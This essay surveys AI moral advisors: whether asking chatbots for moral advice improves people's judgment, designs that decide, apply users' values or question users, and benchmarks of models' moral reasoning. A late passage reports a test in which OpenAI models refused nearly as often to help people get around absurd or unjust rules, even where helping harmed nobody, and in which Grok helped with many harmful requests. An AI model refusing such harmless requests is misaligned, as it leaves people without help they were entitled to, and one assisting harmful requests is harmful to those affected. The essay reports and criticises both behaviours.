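Someone who asks a model for advice may even improve her judgment, because to get useful advice she has to describe the situation, decide which facts matter and say what troubles her. Shen and Tamkin saw programmers spend up to six minutes writing a single question, and thought the effort might have helped them understand the task. She can also raise as many objections as she likes at any hour, which she could do with few friends.

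Whether this adds up to more practice depends on which questions people ask a model and whether they work through the reasons in its replies. Suppose you face 100 moral questions in a year and would think through 20 of them on your own. You start asking a model about 30, including 10 of those 20. You still think through the other 10 by yourself, so you get more practice than before if you work through the reasons in more than 10 of the model's 30 replies. But people probably ask about the questions that already worry them. If the 30 included all 20, you would have to work through 20 of the replies to get as much practice as before.

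There is little evidence on how many replies people work through. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 27 percent of those offered the AI used it mainly for hints or clarifications and 61 percent mainly for answers, but the participants were doing fractions for a small fixed payment. People may care more about their own families, although the users who repeatedly asked Claude for verdicts on their partners presumably cared a great deal.

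The experiments offer little support for another possible defence of AI advice, that it may free effort for harder questions as a calculator frees a student for algebra. The programmers with an assistant saved no significant time on average, and people who had been using GPT-5 were, if anything, quicker to give up on the next problem. Liu and colleagues also argue that fractions are a prerequisite for algebra. Deciding minor moral questions may similarly prepare people for serious ones. Someone who has never had to decide what she owes an uncle over a laptop may struggle to decide what she owes him when he needs looking after.

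The most encouraging example comes from Go. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai cite research in which professional players improved after studying how AI programs play, because they learned strategies they hadn't considered. Someone who asks a model about a quarrel might likewise find a way of looking at it that had never occurred to her. But professional players study these strategies for a living, then test their understanding by playing opponents without the program's help.

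## How an artificial moral advisor could be built

Philosophers have proposed artificial moral advisors, AI systems meant to help people with moral questions. The proposals differ widely in how much they leave users to work out for themselves. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, divide them into exhaustive advisors, which decide for the user, auxiliary advisors, which apply values the user has supplied, and Socratic assistants, which ask questions and leave the decision to the user.

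### Machines that decide

An exhaustive advisor asks you only for the facts. You explain that you promised to sell your laptop to your uncle for $200 and that a stranger has offered $300, and it tells you to sell to your uncle. It doesn't need to say why, because you only have to obey. Lara and Deckers also consider versions in which you don't even have to do that, such as a brain implant that directs what you do.

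The case for an artificial moral advisor is that it could judge better than any of us. James Gips suggested in 1995 that machines might reason better about morality because they are tireless, impartial, consistent and free of emotion. Eric Dietrich (2001) thought evolution had left us prone to lying, cheating and violence, and that we should build morally superior machines to replace us rather than advise us.

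Lara and Deckers object that people disagree about which moral theory the machine should follow. They cite a project that asked over two million people what a driverless car should do in a dilemma and found large differences between cultures. They also argue that a machine everyone obeyed would end moral progress. If people in the nineteenth century had built one, it would have preserved their views on slavery and the role of women, and nobody would have been able to challenge it.

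Another of Lara and Deckers's objections looks weaker now than it did in 2019. They imagine Geoff, who likes mussels and finds some creatures on a beach that look just like them. As he is about to drop them into boiling water, they say "cook me". Geoff might be touched and change his mind, but Lara and Deckers thought a computer would keep treating the creatures as mussels, because it could only apply criteria fixed in advance. They knew of no computer that was at all sensitive to people's moral interests. A language model doesn't work from a fixed list of criteria, and most would probably point out that the creatures had spoken. The philosopher Seth Lazar, whose research group tests models on moral questions, now thinks the best ones probably reason about morality better than the median person (Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*). His assessment doesn't show that models have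 the emotional sensitivity Lara and Deckers consider necessary, but it makes the objections about disagreement and progress more important, because those would apply even to an excellent judge.

### Machines that apply your values

An auxiliary advisor first asks what you care about. Suppose you tell it that keeping your word matters more to you than money, and then describe the two offers. It replies that, given your priorities, you should sell to your uncle. It might rank asking him to release you from the promise second and taking the $300 last. If you had put money first, it might have reversed the order.

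Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose a system of this kind. They argue that people often fail by their own standards because they lack time or information. You may want to recycle a paper cup, for example, without knowing what it is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin go. The advisor's verdicts about what you ought to do are all conditional on your principles, which it can work out by asking you questions. Savulescu and Hannah Maslen suggested in 2015 that an advisor could also monitor a user's body and surroundings for things that impair judgement, so it might warn you not to decide about the laptop tonight because you have hardly slept.

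An advisor that applies whatever values its user holds will sometimes apply bad ones. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore propose that moral experts build in filters to stop it from advising, for example, killing or stealing. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, reply that deciding where to draw the line means taking a moral position, which brings back the disagreement the design was supposed to avoid. Giubilini and Savulescu can answer that liberal societies already enforce a few basic principles on everyone. That justifies a filter against theft, but it doesn't settle what the advisor should do for a user who values $100 more than keeping his promises, which is legal but not obviously reasonable.

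Lara and Deckers object that users are still too passive. Users don't have to understand how their values lead to the recommendation, and if the machine broke down they might judge little better than before. The machine also gives them no reason to question the values themselves. Lara and Deckers point out that Savulescu and Maslen conceded that their system might encourage deference over "deeper reflection".

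Giubilini and Savulescu expect unwelcome advice to make people reflect. If someone tells the advisor that she is a utilitarian, it may advise her to give half her income to charity. She might give a third instead, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian after all. This is plausible when advice is surprising, but most of it won't be. A person who ranks promises above money and is then advised to keep her promise has no reason to reconsider the ranking or the advice.

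In 2024, Giubilini and others proposed a variation called iSAGE, a language model adapted to one user's past decisions and stated views. It would show you what your values seem to be, which may differ from what you would have entered on a form. In the laptop case, it might show that you have kept every promise to a friend this year and broken three to relatives, and you would then have to decide whether you are happy with that.

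### Machines that question you

Lara and Deckers want the user to give the first opinion and make the final decision. You begin by saying that you will take the $300 because your uncle can easily find another laptop. The assistant asks how you know that, and you admit you haven't checked. It asks what he has done since you promised him yours, and you remember that he stopped looking. Then it asks whether you would accept the same excuse from a friend who had promised you a concert ticket and sold it to someone else. You decide to keep your promise without the assistant ever telling you who should get the laptop, and it helps you write to the stranger.

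The advisor would ask questions to test your facts, clarify what you mean by a word like "fair", or show that two of your claims conflict. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues more generally that AI could do better than human teaching at improving people morally only if it aims to make them more able to decide for themselves, rather than to influence their behaviour directly.

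Designers tried simpler versions of this long before language models. One multimedia program dealt with Dax Cowart, a badly burned man who insisted on his right to stop treatment. It showed users interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer, and asked them at intervals whether doctors should have respected his wish. By contrast, an app from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics calculated a score for an option and advised users whether to reconsider it, after they had rated the option for utility, rights, justice, common good and virtue and weighted these criteria. The app called for a fair amount of thinking, but users who wanted a verdict could skip to the score.

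A Socratic assistant also isn't as neutral as it sounds. Lara and Deckers don't want it to favour any moral theory, but they suggest that it should alert users whose conclusions are far from common sense or the law. They say the alert should only prompt users to think more carefully. In a slave-owning society, the assistant would have constantly alerted an opponent of slavery, and perhaps she would have thought more carefully as a result, but it wouldn't have alerted her slave-owning neighbour.

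*AI Moral Enhancement* (2023), by Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels, criticizes the picture of AI as a self-contained oracle and proposes instead a team of AI interlocutors, each representing a different wisdom tradition. If you asked about the laptop, a Confucian interlocutor might start with what younger relatives owe older ones, while a Stoic one might ask why you want the extra $100 so much. You can't obey all of them when they disagree, so you have to judge what they say, unless you just follow the one you usually like best or count votes. If a single language model plays all the parts, they may also share its mistakes.

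### Credible enough to consult

Landes and colleagues divide advisors differently in their paper on design. An authority machine gives advice for users to take at face value, such as "you should order the vegan pizza instead of the steak". An inspiration machine helps users make up their own minds, for example by asking why they might choose the vegan pizza. They class exhaustive and auxiliary advisors as authority machines, and Socratic assistants and iSAGE as inspiration machines.

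Whether a machine is an inspiration machine or an authority machine depends on whether the user treats its output as something to think about or something to follow, not on how the output is worded. Landes and colleagues note that even a flat statement, such as that eating steak is right because you will enjoy it most, can lead a user to examine a reason she had never put into words. The same chatbot could therefore be an inspiration machine for one person and an authority machine for another.

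They admit that this makes an inspiration machine hard to design. Users will ignore it if they think it is only guessing, but if they think it knows the answer, they will do what it says and learn nothing. The advisor therefore has to be credible enough to be worth engaging with, but not so credible that people obey it.

The dilemma is less serious if a person can trust an advisor about some things and not others. Sonja trusted Billy to check her statistics, but not about what she found. In *Credible LLMs*, Löschke (2025) similarly distinguishes credible advice, which gives you reasons from a particular field to use in your own deliberation, from trustworthy advice, which takes account of everything that bears on your good and may settle what you should do. To be credible, a language model must be reliable, must not nudge users toward a choice or tell them what they want to hear, and must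 make clear where its expertise ends. A credible advisor on the laptop might report what similar machines sell for and state that it has no information about your uncle. Löschke adds that, however we should treat human experts' advice, we should weigh an AI system's advice alongside our other reasons, because only this keeps people meaningfully in control.

Adjusting an advisor's reputation may not change what people do, though. People followed AdviceAI's sensible-looking verdicts despite its terrible record, so a modest disclaimer is unlikely to stop them. A designer who wants users to think for themselves would do better to withhold the verdict, at least until users have given their own answer.

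### Whether the advisor should hold back its verdict

It is hard for an advisor to withhold its verdict, because a question can imply one. Landes and colleagues give the example "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?", which most people would take as a criticism of the steak. How much such a question tells you depends on when the advisor asks it. Suppose you think your choice is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the advisor privately judges such questions correctly 80 percent of the time. If it asks only when it judges your choice wrong, its question should raise your estimate that you are wrong from 50 to 80 percent. If it asks regardless of its judgment, your estimate should stay at 50 percent.

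| When it asks "are you sure?" | Probability that your choice is right once it asks |
|---|---|
| Only when it disagrees with you | 0.20 |
| Always when it disagrees, and half the time when it agrees | 0.40 |
| Every time | 0.50 |

In the first row, the question amounts to a verdict, and a user who changes her mind because of it has deferred. If the advisor asks everyone the same question, the question doesn't reveal the advisor's view of her case. But a useful assistant must choose questions that suit the case, and asking "What has your uncle done since you promised him the laptop?" directs her attention to a point in his favour. The advisor could balance this by asking what the money would mean to her. But any change that made its choice of questions completely uninformative would also make the questions useless.

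Users may also just want an answer. Landes and colleagues recognize that thinking through moral questions is tiring, that having your inconsistencies pointed out can be infuriating, and that people expect AI assistants to make life easier. Most people who had GPT-5 for fraction problems used it mainly to get answers. Someone who asks about the laptop and receives six questions can get a recommendation from another chatbot in seconds. If most users leave for this reason, the assistant can't help them, however well it would have taught them.

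As a compromise, the advisor could ask for the user's own view, give a recommendation with reasons, and then ask her to apply those reasons to another case, such as the promised sofa. The user would speak first and last, as Lara and Deckers want, though they would probably dislike the recommendation in between. Some people will type anything in the first box to reach the answer, but others will have made a judgement they can compare with the advisor's.

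Urgent decisions leave no time for Socratic questioning. Giubilini and Savulescu think people most need an advisor in emergencies, because fear distorts their judgement. They note that outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which harm far more people, did not. An advisor could quickly tell an official which policy would work while best respecting people's privacy and freedom. A defender of Socratic assistants can accept verdicts in emergencies and leave the questions until afterwards, when the official could ask why the advisor had ruled out a quarantine and whether she would make the same choice next time. This exception would rarely apply to the questions people ask chatbots about their relatives, since few are as urgent as they feel.

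The designs also suit people with different weaknesses. Peter might answer a Socratic assistant's questions about sexism fluently and still choose the wrong housemate, because his answers rely on the same faulty judgement. An auxiliary advisor could tell him that an applicant's remark was sexist by his own standards. Giubilini and Savulescu mention similar cases of committed egalitarians whose judgements still show racial bias. But a man who has never thought sexism mattered has more need of questions, because an auxiliary advisor would apply the values that already lead him astray. Neither man can easily tell which advisor he needs, since he may think he already judges perfectly well.

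Another possible answer to the critics of verdicts is for the advisor to give its reasons, though this may not be enough. Landes and colleagues say that an advisor that offers no reasons operates as an authority machine, and Galatolo and colleagues think people improve through exposure to sound and convincing moral reasoning. But adding reasons made little or no detectable difference to how far people followed advice, so a paragraph of reasons under the verdict may not change how they reach their decisions. A good advisor should still give reasons, because people can't weigh reasons they haven't received. It should also give the user something to do with them, such as saying which reason she finds weakest or what would have to change for the stranger to have the better claim.

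### Scoring models as moral assistants

A designer also needs a model capable enough to serve as the advisor. Galatolo and colleagues built a benchmark, AMAeval, to test this. It starts with a scenario, such as a doctor whose terminally ill patient wants help to die, and a broad value, such as the sanctity of life. In one kind of task, the model must derive a specific rule from the value, for instance that the doctor should uphold the sanctity of life. In the other, it must decide whether an action satisfies or contradicts the rule. The model judges reasoning that GPT-4o models generated and also produces its own.

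The highest overall score, out of a maximum of 100, was 62, by the open model Qwen 2.5-32B. Its results on the separate parts were:

| | Deriving a rule from a value | Applying a rule to an action |
|---|---|---|
| Judging given reasoning as people did | 39% | 71% |
| Producing reasoning that passed | 70% | 97% |

Galatolo and colleagues conclude that models find it harder to derive rules than to apply them. This matters for an advisor because people who know that they value loyalty often don't know what it requires in a given situation. But the first row exaggerates the difference, since judging a derivation meant choosing among five ratings, while judging an application meant choosing between two. The second row is a fairer comparison, but another model did the grading and agreed with the human judges only 75 percent of the time, so the 97 percent pass rate it gave is hard to interpret.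 The benchmark also left out reasoning models and commercial ones, including those behind the most popular chatbots.

An advisor must first be able to notice what matters in a situation, and *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability. Six models and members of the public analysed short moral cases, and nearly 600 human judges, with no models among them, compared the answers in pairs. On published cases, no model did worse than the public on any measure. But in a second experiment, with 12 new cases that had less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail, three of the six models did significantly worse at picking out the morally relevant features. By a calculation from the published estimates, judges would have preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the public's about 54 percent of the time in the first experiment but only 41 percent in the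 second.

Kilov and colleagues gave the public some advantage by choosing the best of several human answers to each case. The judges may also have been responding to style, and they rated professional philosophers no higher than anyone else. Still, the results suggest that an assistant could miss an important detail in a real request. For example, a person asking about the laptop may mention only in passing, among complaints about the old keyboard, that her uncle stopped looking. An assistant that misses this detail won't ask about it.

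All six models are now old. According to Lazar, his group has since repeated the test on 1,000 generated cases, adding irrelevant details or a surrounding chat, and newer models picked out much the same features with or without these distractions. This shows that the models are hard to distract, but not that their lists were right, since a model that overlooked the uncle both times would have done equally well. Lazar says that the test may not be demanding enough.

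He also disputes the low marks that models received on MoReBench, a set of 1,000 cases for which philosophers had written detailed marking criteria. The best models met about 60 to 70 percent of the criteria, but nobody had measured how well people would do on it. When his group had models write the criteria, as the philosophers had done, the models' scores rose as high as 89 percent, and some of the remaining difference came from ambiguities in the philosophers' versions. He concludes that models either can already reason well about single written cases or soon will.

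### From good answers to better judges

A company could train such a model to behave like any of the advisors above, so much depends on what companies want. Lazar prefers Anthropic's approach to Claude, which he describes as grounded in open-ended moral reasoning, to OpenAI's, which he finds legalistic. His group asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, in cases where helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not a rule deserved respect. xAI's Grok helped with almost everything, including many harmful requests, while Claude and Google's Gemini did better at telling which requests deserved help. Lazar blames the OpenAI models' refusals on the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The test measured only the models' behavior, so this explanation is his interpretation.

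An advisor that treats every rule as binding would be a poor Socratic assistant as well as a poor authority. If a nurse wonders whether to break an absurd hospital rule for a frightened patient, the advisor might keep asking whether she realizes that this is against the rules. Lazar thinks that models will also have to judge when to support people's own thinking and when to do it for them, and that this judgment takes more moral skill than most people have.

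The benchmarks can't show whether a model has that skill, because they score its answers rather than its effect on users. To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign people to a questioning assistant, an advisor that gives verdicts with reasons, an advisor that asks for the user's view first, or no advisor. After a few months, they would take the advisors away and see how well people handled new cases. The results from the version of GPT-4 designed to support students' own work give some reason to expect the questioning assistant to do better than the one that gives verdicts. But researchers would have to test everyone assigned to the questioning assistant, including those who quit early. Otherwise, it might seem more effective than it was because the users who stayed already liked to think for themselves.
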